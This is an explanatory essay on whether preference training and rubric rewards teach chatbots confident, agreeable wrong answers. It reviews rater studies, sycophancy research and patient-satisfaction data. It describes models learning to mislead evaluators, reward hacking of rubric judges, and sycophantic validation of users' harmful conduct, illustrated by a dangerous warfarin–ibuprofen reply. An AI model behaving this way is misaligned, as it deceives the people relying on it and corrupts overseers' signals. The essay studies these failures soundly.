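# Whether models learn persuasive error when raters reward manner over accuracy

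## How ratings and rubrics train a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that continue text. Developers turn them into assistants through further training. Part of this is preference training, in which the model is trained to produce answers that raters, or a model imitating raters, score highly. A rater is a person who scores or compares answers, such as a paid contractor or a user pressing a thumbs-up button. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

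A rater can respond to an answer's accuracy, its manner, or both. An answer is accurate if what it says is true and any advice it gives is right for the case. Its manner is how it comes across: its tone, confidence, length and layout, and how much it agrees with the user.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot could reply briefly and flatly that he shouldn't, because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and suggest that he ask a pharmacist about another painkiller. Or it could express sympathy about the knee, explain that ibuprofen is a trusted anti-inflammatory, and assure him that it is fine with warfarin as long as he takes it with food. The second answer would do for many people with a sore knee, but it is dangerous for this man. It is also friendlier, more detailed and more confident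 than the first, and the remark about food sounds like something a pharmacist would know. If those qualities make people more likely to believe it, the answer is a persuasive error, meaning a wrong answer whose presentation makes people more likely to accept it as right.

A kind, full answer could also have warned him not to take ibuprofen, and would probably have been the best of all. The worry is what a model learns when a developer trains it on many thousands of raters' choices between answers like these.

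### Preference training, step by step

The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model responds to a question instead of continuing its text.

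The researchers then sampled four to nine answers to each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more pairs. About 40 contractors ranked the answers, and they agreed with one another roughly 73% of the time.

People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer during training, so the researchers fitted a reward model, a language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting it means adjusting it until the gap between two answers' numbers matches how often people prefer one to the other:

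probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the number the reward model returns. If A and B score the same, the formula gives 50%; if A scores one point more, it gives about 73%. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. The reward model is trained on answers and raters' choices, so any feature that helps predict those choices can raise the score, whether it is a correct dose or a reassuring tone.

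In the last step, the developer uses this score to train the assistant itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the model in training as a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers. For the warfarin question, a policy might put 70% of its probability on answers that warn against ibuprofen and 5% on answers that recommend it, with the rest spread over vaguer replies. Training changes these percentages. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them, and the relative weight of each affects the result.

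Left to itself, this process can push a model into odd corners where the score is high and the text is nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise, in the notation of Shapira and colleagues, is

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it grows large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever have given. A larger β weakens the penalty and gives the score more influence over the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a regularly updated textbook, describes this penalty as still the usual safeguard in 2026. The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the starting model but not in which direction, so a shift towards confident error is penalised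 no more than an equally large shift towards the truth.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but they still rely on the same choices by raters. Developers also intend preference training to change a model's manner. Lambert describes this training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and argues that style is crucial to how readers take in information. A change in tone becomes a problem if it also changes which claims people believe.

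### Two things called a rubric

In the older sense, a rubric is a set of written instructions for human raters. The one that Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors defined three qualities an answer should have: helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. While collecting training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first, above truthfulness. For the final evaluations, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. A much more helpful answer could still beat a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

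In the newer sense, a rubric is a weighted checklist that a machine applies during training. Such checklists were developed because some answers are hard to check. In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters because software can compare a result with the known solution or run the code. Advice on warfarin can't be checked this way. Reward models trained on human preferences can score it instead, but they tend to favor surface features like length and formatting. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to use checklists. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that a single opaque score doesn't show why one answer beat another, whereas a person can read and edit a list of criteria.

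Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. A judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion, then returned a yes or a no for every item. The standard formula turns those verdicts into a score between 0 and 1:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

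The weights in their experiments were 1.0 for a criterion labelled essential, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a "pitfall", a common mistake that the answer should avoid. A made-up rubric for the warfarin question might have four items: warns of bleeding (essential), points to a pharmacist or a safer painkiller (important), sounds kind (optional) and avoids endorsing the combination (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. The flat, correct answer meets everything except kindness and scores 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. The friendly, wrong one meets only the kindness item and scores 0.3/2.9, or about 0.10.

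That rubric works because whoever wrote it thought of the bleeding. Lambert reprints another example, for a request that a museum curator might make for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include exactly five objects, different cultures, a sense of intrigue, engaging language and a consistent format, but only one covers accuracy. That criterion also covers clear and well-organised writing, and it is in the lower of two priority classes. A well-written description of an artefact that never existed could pass most of the criteria.

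*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of the formula in which a criterion can also describe a fault and carry a negative weight, and an answer earns credit for avoiding the fault. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better than the fixed sum. The plain sum matters most for what follows, because it lets a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another.

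Much rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), to update the model based on the scores its answers receive. Nine of the nineteen methods in Shan and Shao's overview use GRPO or an extension of it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. As *RePO* (2025) points out, the model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same score.

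Gunjal and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per prompt and compared them with one another. If all sixteen recommended ibuprofen to the man on warfarin, the mistake would not lower any answer's score relative to the others. The rubric's other criteria, including kindness, would then determine which wrong answers the model learned to give more often.

### Correctness, approval and the proxy

It helps to distinguish what developers want, what people approve and the reward that training increases. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol to set up an experiment on whether training makes wrong answers more convincing.

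| Reward | What it measures | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| R* | True correctness, usually settled by experts without a time limit | Whether the advice is safe for this man |
| R-human | What individual raters approve, often in a hurry | Whether a rater who reads the answer accepts it |
| R-train | The cheap automatic score that training raises | The number from the reward model |

Experts with unlimited time cost too much to consult at scale, so R-human stands in for R*. Human raters are still too expensive to consult at every training step, so R-train stands in for R-human and inherits its weaknesses. If rhetoric sways the raters, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably reward rhetoric too. A policy that learns rhetoric because the reward model scores it highly may then sway the raters as well.

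Rubrics keep this chain but replace the reward model's number with a judge model's score. Mahmoud and colleagues state that this score is still a proxy reward, so training can raise it without raising the quality it stands for. To see how far the two diverge, they had a panel of three stronger models rescore the same answers on the same rubrics. They call the panel a better reference but not the truth, which seems right because even a stricter judge cannot score what the rubric leaves out.

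The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In model training the result is often reward hacking, where the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls. The model gets better at what the proxy measures, on new questions as well as old ones, so it isn't just memorising answers. The problem is that the proxy measures something slightly different from what the developer wanted.

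### Three claims that need separate evidence

For a model to learn persuasive error from its raters, the raters must reward manner over accuracy, training must pass this preference on to the model, and the model must become more convincing when it is wrong, not just more polished.

Manner and accuracy are often correlated in everyday ratings because people who know a subject also tend to explain it well, so a rater who picks the fluent answer may also be picking the right one. To tell which influences raters more, we need cases where the better-sounding answer is less accurate, as in the warfarin pair.

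A bias among raters does not necessarily carry over to the model. The same ratings contain information about truth, other training signals may outweigh them, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model may keep the effect small. InstructGPT's contractors ranked training answers with helpfulness above truthfulness, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the finished model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On tasks like summarising a given text, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of the improvement may have come from the imitation step, since the comparison is with GPT-3 before any of this training. Even so, researchers need to compare a model before and after training, because they can't infer its behaviour from the instructions its raters followed.

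The claim about conviction is the easiest to mistake for a weaker one. A model can exploit its proxy without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, with summaries that people could barely read. Approval can also rise without evaluators accepting a larger share of wrong answers. In an invented example, a model gets 50 of 100 questions right before training, and evaluators accept 45 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 65 in all. After training they accept 75. The model might now get 70 right, with evaluators accepting 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Or it might still get 50 right, with evaluators accepting 45 of those and 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, stays at 40% in the first case and rises to 60% in the second.

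The false positive rate can rise even when the model argues no better than before, because a model that stops making crude mistakes leaves only subtle ones, which evaluators miss more often. Wen and colleagues therefore calculate the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

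## What raters reward when asked to judge quality

Raters can recognize an answer's tone at a glance, but checking whether the answer is true takes work. If they rely on a confident tone instead of checking, they should catch fewer mistakes in confident answers than in hesitant ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this on five language models of the time in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

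### Confident answers and missed mistakes

The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told them to be authoritative and persuasive, to be cautious and uncertain, to use technical language, or to use words a child would understand. Crowdworkers marked the answers for factual errors and other faults, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Because style could also affect how many mistakes a model made, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude cases where the model refused to respond.

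| Style requested | Answers with a factual error, by the crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported them more often in the cautious answers. They reported errors at a bit over half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, and at about one eleventh of it for assertive ones. Technical language had no such effect. The crowdworkers reported similar error rates for simple and technical answers, and the researchers found fewer errors in the technical ones, so taking jargon as a sign of knowledge would not have misled a rater much here.

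Assertive answers also got slightly higher quality scores than answers with no style instruction, and cautious answers got the lowest. The raters therefore gave higher scores to a style with twice the errors. This comes close to the warfarin example, but the answers differed in more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. One model's cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin consisted of a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and a method for ordinary gin. A rater could mark that answer down for its content without being misled by its tone.

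The sample is also small. With 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is fewer than ten answers, and the people who counted the errors also held the hypothesis. The claim that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers is much safer than the claim that assertive answers contained more errors.

In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of fault in 900 answers and another group give the answers overall quality scores. The researchers then estimated how much each fault lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting text the user had supplied lowered it far less. The people giving the scores may have cared little about these errors, or they may not have noticed them, since nobody had asked them to look.

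Asking raters about truth separately only partly solves this problem. The study included some answers that a model had written to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although a statement doesn't become false because it answers the wrong question. Raters seem to form a general impression of an answer that affects how they judge its facts.

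### Inferring accuracy from what is visible

Psychologists describe this kind of inference with the lens model. A person judging something often can't observe the quality that matters, so they infer it from cues they can observe, much as a patient might judge a doctor's competence from the doctor's manner. The inference goes well if the cues accompany the quality and the person gives each cue about the weight it deserves. The remark about food in the warfarin example is a misleading cue.

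Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied the lens model to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. They analysed the ratings 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers. "Factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind helpful and relevant at 89.6. Reflecting the participant's own values came last at 54.2. Each participant then opened several conversations, saw up to four models answer the same prompt, and rated every answer.

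To find which features of an answer went with a high rating, the researchers compared answers to the same prompt from the same person, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length mattered most. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals got 5.6 more points out of 100. Similarity in meaning to the prompt added 3.7 points and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and disclaimers about being an AI subtracted 2.1. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

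The survey did not ask about length, lists, refusals, praise or cheerfulness, yet measures of these five features explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the seven measures the researchers had designed to match the survey's attributes. The model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation between answers to the same prompt. Adding the seven designed measures raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6%, which still left most of the variation unexplained. The 5.6 points for length are small compared with the 52 points that typically separated the best and worst answers in a conversation.

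The study can't support the conclusion that people say they want facts and then reward length, because the researchers had no record of which answers were true. They used a text proxy for factuality instead, counting numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, on the idea that factual writing contains many figures and names. An invented date raises this score as much as a real one, and a correct explanation without names or figures adds nothing to it. The proxy was barely related even to the participants' own impressions of factuality. Even if it had been completely unrelated to their quality ratings, that would be little evidence about whether raters value truth.

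Length, however, did correlate with those impressions. After each conversation, participants rated how factual and informative their preferred answer had been, and they tended to rate longer answers higher. The correlation was weak, but it was the strongest among the twelve features. Part of it may be sensible, since the survey item combines two qualities, and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate.

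Participants' ratings also reflected their stated priorities. Those who put more weight on an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. Pairing people's priorities with the wrong attributes made the pattern disappear. So people seem to reward factuality as they perceive it, and length is one influence on that perception.

PRISM isn't good evidence that people like padding either. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were told to keep their answers under 50 words, and at that length an extra sentence may add something the reader needs. In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. In Hosking and colleagues' data, too, quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

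### When the user is wrong

A long or confident answer can be true or false, but an answer that agrees with a mistaken user can't be accurate. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is false or unwise.

The standard early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which examined models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. According to the summary in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher ratings, and training on those ratings could make models less truthful.

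Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conduct rather than factual beliefs. They tested 11 models on accounts of what users had done and found that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Taken literally, this is a ratio, so if people approved of 40 users in 100, the models would approve of about 60. Writers sometimes use the same wording for a gap of 49 percentage points, which would put the models at 89. Stanford University (2026), where the team works, also presents the figure as a ratio and applies it to general requests for advice and prompts based on Reddit posts. For a further set of prompts about harmful behaviour, including deceit and illegal acts, it reports that the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time.

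The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants who received validating advice became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair the relationship. They also preferred the validating assistant and trusted it more. In one experiment from an earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Across the preprint's experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

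The technology news site The Decoder reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI removed the effect. This suggests that the validating assistant's endorsement, rather than its friendliness, accounted for most of it.

These experiments are weaker evidence about false statements of fact. Advice about a quarrel has no answer known to be correct, and other people's responses are a reasonable but fallible standard for judging it. Participants were also judging advice about conduct, where it is pleasant to be told that you are right. Someone comparing two explanations of how a vaccine works has much less at stake.

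For factual matters, there is some evidence in the other direction. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) examined three collections of human ratings for 40 traits. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled which answer in each pair showed a trait more, such as being longer, being friendlier, or agreeing with the user even though the user was factually wrong. The paper then compared these labels with the answers that people had chosen.

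In the MultiPref collection, annotators judged answers to prompts from existing datasets. When one answer agreed more with a user's factual mistake, they chose it only about 32% of the time. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models, chose such answers about 65% of the time. In PRISM, the rate was about 46%.

Such pairs are rare. The AI annotator found them in 2% of MultiPref comparisons and 5% of those in the other two collections, so each figure rests on a few hundred pairs at most. The results may differ partly because Arena users judge answers to their own prompts. To a user who holds a false belief, an answer that confirms it will look accurate as well as agreeable, a problem that MultiPref annotators judging a stranger's prompt don't have. But PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts and showed no such preference, so this can't be the whole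 explanation.

### Friendliness is not a reliable advantage

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), who also worked on the sycophancy experiments, found in *HUMT DUMT* that people prefer chatbots that talk less like a friend, even if they like being agreed with. Their measure, HumT, uses the small language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said", compared with "it said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low.

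In five collections of preferences, the answers people chose scored, on average, as less human-like in tone, less warm and more socially distant than the ones they rejected. The differences were small. The widest gap was in PRISM, where the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like. Greetings seemed to be an exception, but the difference there was not statistically significant.

The researchers also trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with those of the original model. People preferred the less human-like version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their comments, some said they liked the original because it was friendly and personable, while others found it too friendly or objected to a machine saying it was sorry. Several liked the less human-like answers because they gave more information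 in fewer words.

This last reason suggests that HumT may be measuring something besides tone. People may be rejecting delay rather than warmth. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected answer cheerfully offers to help with a piece of code, while the preferred answer explains how to write it. In another, the rejected answer asks for more context, while the preferred one starts the task.

The data from Findeis and colleagues suggest the opposite. Raters chose the friendlier answer about 71% of the time in MultiPref, 62% in PRISM and 53% in Chatbot Arena. Both studies used PRISM, so their disagreement must come partly from their measures. HumT scores only the first 300 characters, based on who might plausibly have said them. The AI annotator compares two complete answers, and a friendlier answer may well be fuller and more useful too. On present evidence, a friendly tone helps in some settings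 and does little or nothing in others. A neutral tone also failed to remove the effect of validating advice. Together, these findings suggest that raters respond more to being told they are right than to friendly phrasing.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, the first of which involved trivia questions answered by an AI. People rated the more human-like agents higher but were more likely to comply with those that sounded robotic, so a high rating doesn't prove that an answer has persuaded anyone. The confidence experiment, in which crowdworkers judged whether the facts were correct, is more direct evidence about persuasive error than any study of which chatbot people like.

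### How often truth decides the choice

The collections that Findeis and colleagues examined also allow a rough comparison between manner and accuracy. They report agreement between the AI annotator's label and the human choice as Cohen's kappa, or κ, which is 0 when the two agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. With two answers in random order, chance is 50%, so

share of pairs in which people chose the answer with more of the trait = (1 + κ) / 2

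The table gives this share and, in brackets, the percentage of pairs in which the AI annotator detected any difference between the answers.

| The answer that... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is longer | 68% (96) | 58% (96) | 64% (94) |
| has more structured formatting | 75% (47) | 62% (71) | 73% (20) |
| makes more confident statements | 65% (22) | 62% (43) | 61% (44) |
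| admits more limits or uncertainty | 53% (14) | 41% (27) | 48% (36) |
| is more factually correct | 76% (14) | 68% (30) | 76% (26) |

When the AI annotator judged one answer to be more correct, people usually chose that answer. In all three collections, correctness predicted their choice better than length or confidence did. This makes it unlikely that raters are indifferent to truth.

In MultiPref, one answer was longer in 96 pairs out of 100, but the annotator saw a difference in correctness in only 14. In the other 86, raters couldn't have chosen by accuracy if the answers were equally accurate or if they missed the difference. Across the whole collection, their choices therefore give more information about length than about accuracy. The researchers multiply κ by the share of relevant pairs to get a score they call strength. In MultiPref, this score is 0.34 for length and 0.07 for correctness.

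Even the 76% for correctness may be too high. Two of the paper's authors labelled 101 pairs to test the AI annotator. Where both they and the annotator saw a difference, they agreed on which answer was longer 95% of the time, but on which was more correct only 64% of the time. The annotator also tended to call an answer more correct when it was longer, better formatted and more confident. Correct answers may really tend to have these qualities, or the AI may be inferring correctness from manner, as people do in the lens model. If the AI is making that inference, some of the measured agreement about correctness is only agreement about which answer looks correct.

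Expertise slightly reduces raters' preference for length. In MultiPref, the strength score for this preference was about 0.31 among expert annotators and 0.37 among non-experts.

The evidence that raters reward manner is most consistent for length and tidy formatting, followed closely by confidence. People clearly reward agreement when they ask about their own conduct, but it is much less clear that they do when they are wrong about a fact. Kirk and colleagues, who brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later, also list sycophancy and verbosity among the traits that people reward in short-term evaluations.

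Raters mostly seem to reward false answers because they overlook the errors, not because they knowingly prefer falsehoods. Errors are easiest to overlook in confident answers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the assertive answers contained a factual error, but crowdworkers who could use a search engine reported errors in about 2% of all the assertive answers.

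## Patient satisfaction and clinical outcomes

Patients who rate doctors face much the same difficulty as people who rate chatbots. They can tell whether a doctor listened and explained things clearly, but usually can't tell whether the diagnosis was right or the prescription necessary.

Health systems attach consequences to these ratings anyway. NHS trusts in England, public bodies that run hospitals and other services, have had to survey their patients every year since 2002 (Coulter, 2006, *Can patients assess the quality of health care?*). Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, ties part of hospitals' payment to a performance score, and patient surveys made up 30% of that score in fiscal year 2014 (Hays, 2015, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, a talk by a UCLA health researcher). At Kaiser Permanente Southern California, doctors receive a small monthly bonus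 if their average satisfaction score is at least 9 out of 10, and the scores count towards promotion (Sharp and colleagues, 2017, *Low-Value Antibiotic Prescribing and Clinical Factors Influencing Patient Satisfaction*).

Medicine has a long record of what can happen when patients' approval becomes a target. The best-known finding is that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die. Later work has weakened the usual explanation for this, but not the evidence that patients struggle to judge the technical quality of their care.

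### The study linking satisfaction to mortality

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, used a national survey that follows a representative sample of Americans for two years. They studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year, measuring satisfaction in the first year and medical care and spending in the second. For the 36,428 people who joined the survey between 2000 and 2005, they also searched death records up to the end of 2006, a mean follow-up of 3.9 years.

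The satisfaction score averaged five answers. Four were about how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient. The fifth was an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. The score therefore largely measures communication, and none of the questions covered whether patients had received the treatment they wanted.

The researchers divided people into four groups by satisfaction and compared the most satisfied group with the least satisfied. They adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic illness, self-rated health and earlier use of care, among other factors.

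| Outcome | Most satisfied compared with least satisfied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency department visit | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Any hospital admission | Odds ratio 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Total spending | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% |
| Death | Hazard ratio 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio above 1 means the event was more likely in the top group. Both differences are small. After adjustment, the top group's share of people with an emergency visit was about one percentage point lower, and its share with a hospital admission was about one point higher.

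A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups over time, counting only the people still alive at each moment. In this study 1,396 people died, a little under 1% of the sample per year. If 10 in every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died each year, a hazard ratio of 1.26 would mean between 12 and 13 deaths per 1,000 among the most satisfied. The interval around this estimate means the data are consistent with a death rate anywhere from 5% to 53% higher among the most satisfied.

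Fenton and colleagues suggested that unneeded care might be responsible. Patients often ask for tests and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients leave happier. But unneeded drugs and operations can cause harm. The researchers noted that the most satisfied group had more hospital admissions but fewer emergency visits. Urgent admissions often begin in an emergency department, so the additional ones may have been for less urgent treatment. They also cited Medicare research in which patients in regions with more intensive care were more satisfied with some aspects of it, but its quality was no better and mortality was higher.

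If they were right, doctors were earning better ratings through care that left patients worse off, a close medical counterpart to reward hacking. The survey data can't confirm this because they don't show what patients asked for or which treatments were unnecessary. Mortality also didn't rise steadily with satisfaction. Compared with the least satisfied group, the two middle groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither clearly different from 1.

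Illness could also explain the result. Seriously ill people may get more of their doctors' time, appreciate it, and die sooner for reasons unrelated to their ratings. Fenton and colleagues considered this and found that satisfied patients reported better health on average. When they excluded the sickest patients, based on self-rated health and the number of chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44. But they measured chronic disease by counting eight conditions, including diabetes, asthma and arthritis. The count treated mild and advanced cases alike and did not include cancer.

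### A second analysis of the same data

Within months, *Satisfied to Death* (2012), a letter in the journal that had published the study, proposed several methodological reasons for the result. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2014) then reanalysed the same survey and death records in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*.

Xu and colleagues' main change was to separate deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it could not. A doctor can't do much to prevent the death of someone with end-stage pancreatic cancer. If satisfied patients die sooner because they receive worse care, the difference should show up among deaths that care can influence. According to Hays's summary, only 21% of the 1,287 deaths were ones that care might have prevented. The total is lower than in the original study, at least partly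 because Xu and colleagues excluded people who died in the baseline year.

| Comparison | Hazard ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Most satisfied against least satisfied, deaths that care could not prevent | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Most satisfied against least satisfied, preventable deaths | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| Most satisfied in both years against least satisfied in both years, all deaths | 1.09 | 0.54 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The higher mortality had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only among deaths that doctors could not have prevented. We would expect this if some patients were already dying and their doctors had been especially attentive.

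The ratios for the two kinds of death, 1.26 and 1.23, are almost the same, so the table does not show that satisfaction affects one kind and not the other. The p-values differ largely because there were only about 270 preventable deaths, compared with about 1,000 others. For preventable deaths, a 95% interval calculated from the p-value runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.85, which is compatible with a modest benefit from satisfaction, no effect, or a large harm.

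The reanalysis weakens the causal explanation. If poor care caused the difference in mortality, we would not expect an equally large difference among people whom good care could not have saved. Something else must account for much of this second difference, and it may account for the first as well. The test is imperfect because aggressive treatment can hasten a death that no treatment could have prevented. Hays concludes that improving patients' experience does not lead to inappropriate care, but these results can't support a claim that strong.

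Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents had moved to a different satisfaction group a year later, and Hays notes that more than half of the deaths came over two years after the rating. If satisfaction causes harm, the harm should be clearest in people who were highly satisfied in both years. Their hazard ratio was only 1.09, although this estimate is also too uncertain to rule out an effect.

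Of the five questions analysed separately, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with patients was significantly associated with mortality, with a hazard ratio of 1.17. The question about listening carefully had a ratio of 0.98. Doctors probably spend longer with patients who are seriously ill, so this pattern also fits the illness explanation. But with five questions, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

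Serious illness doesn't always improve ratings. *Mortality Risk and Patient Experience*, a 2016 hospital study, found that patients at high risk of dying were less likely to give favourable reports of doctors' communication. Fenton's sample came from the general population rather than a hospital, but the 2016 result is still a reason not to treat the illness explanation as settled.

Fenton's team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019). Among 92,952 adults, satisfaction was not associated with death over two years after adjustment for social and demographic factors. When the researchers also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied group had a hazard ratio of 1.57 (confidence interval 1.25 to 1.98). This time the hazard ratio rose steadily with satisfaction. Further adjustment for smoking,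 disease and use of care did not reduce it.

The link existed only among women, which is hard to explain if pleasing patients simply leads to dangerous care. The researchers suggested that some characteristic of satisfied women might be responsible.

There may be a statistical reason why the link appeared only after adjustment for health. Cheerful people may give higher ratings both to their doctors and to their own health. If a cheerful patient and a gloomy one both describe their health as good, the cheerful one may be sicker. Comparing people with the same self-rated health could then make satisfaction look harmful. This is only a possibility, but other research shows that ratings depend partly on the person giving them. Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020), in *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, surveyed 13,902 hospital patients and found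 that those who preferred to leave decisions to their doctor were more satisfied.

### Whether unneeded care earns better ratings

Fenton's explanation assumes that patients are happier when they receive care they don't need. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections are a way to test this, because viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Martinez and colleagues studied 8,437 patients who had consulted a doctor online about a respiratory infection (*Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores*, NEJM, 2018). Of these patients, 66% received an antibiotic, and individual doctors' prescribing rates ranged from 19% to 90%. Doctors who prescribed antibiotics more often tended to have higher ratings. The correlation was 0.41, so prescribing rates statistically accounted for about 17% of the variation in ratings.

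Advisory Board (2018), a healthcare research firm, reports that doctors got five stars from 90% of patients prescribed an antibiotic, 86% of those prescribed something else and 72% of those prescribed nothing. Most of the gap is therefore between getting a prescription and getting none. Perhaps patients want some remedy, or a sign that the doctor has taken them seriously, more than they want an antibiotic. Patients who left without a prescription may also have differed in other ways, since treatments weren't assigned at random.

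The difference was smaller in face-to-face care. Sharp and colleagues examined 5,169 visits for uncomplicated sinusitis at Kaiser Permanente. Patients gave favourable scores after 79.5% of visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription and 75.4% of those that didn't. Even if the antibiotic caused the whole difference, a doctor would have to prescribe it to about 25 patients to gain one additional favourable score. Seeing one's own assigned doctor mattered much more, roughly doubling the odds of a favourable score. Only 18% of patients who received the survey answered it, so these results may not represent all patients.

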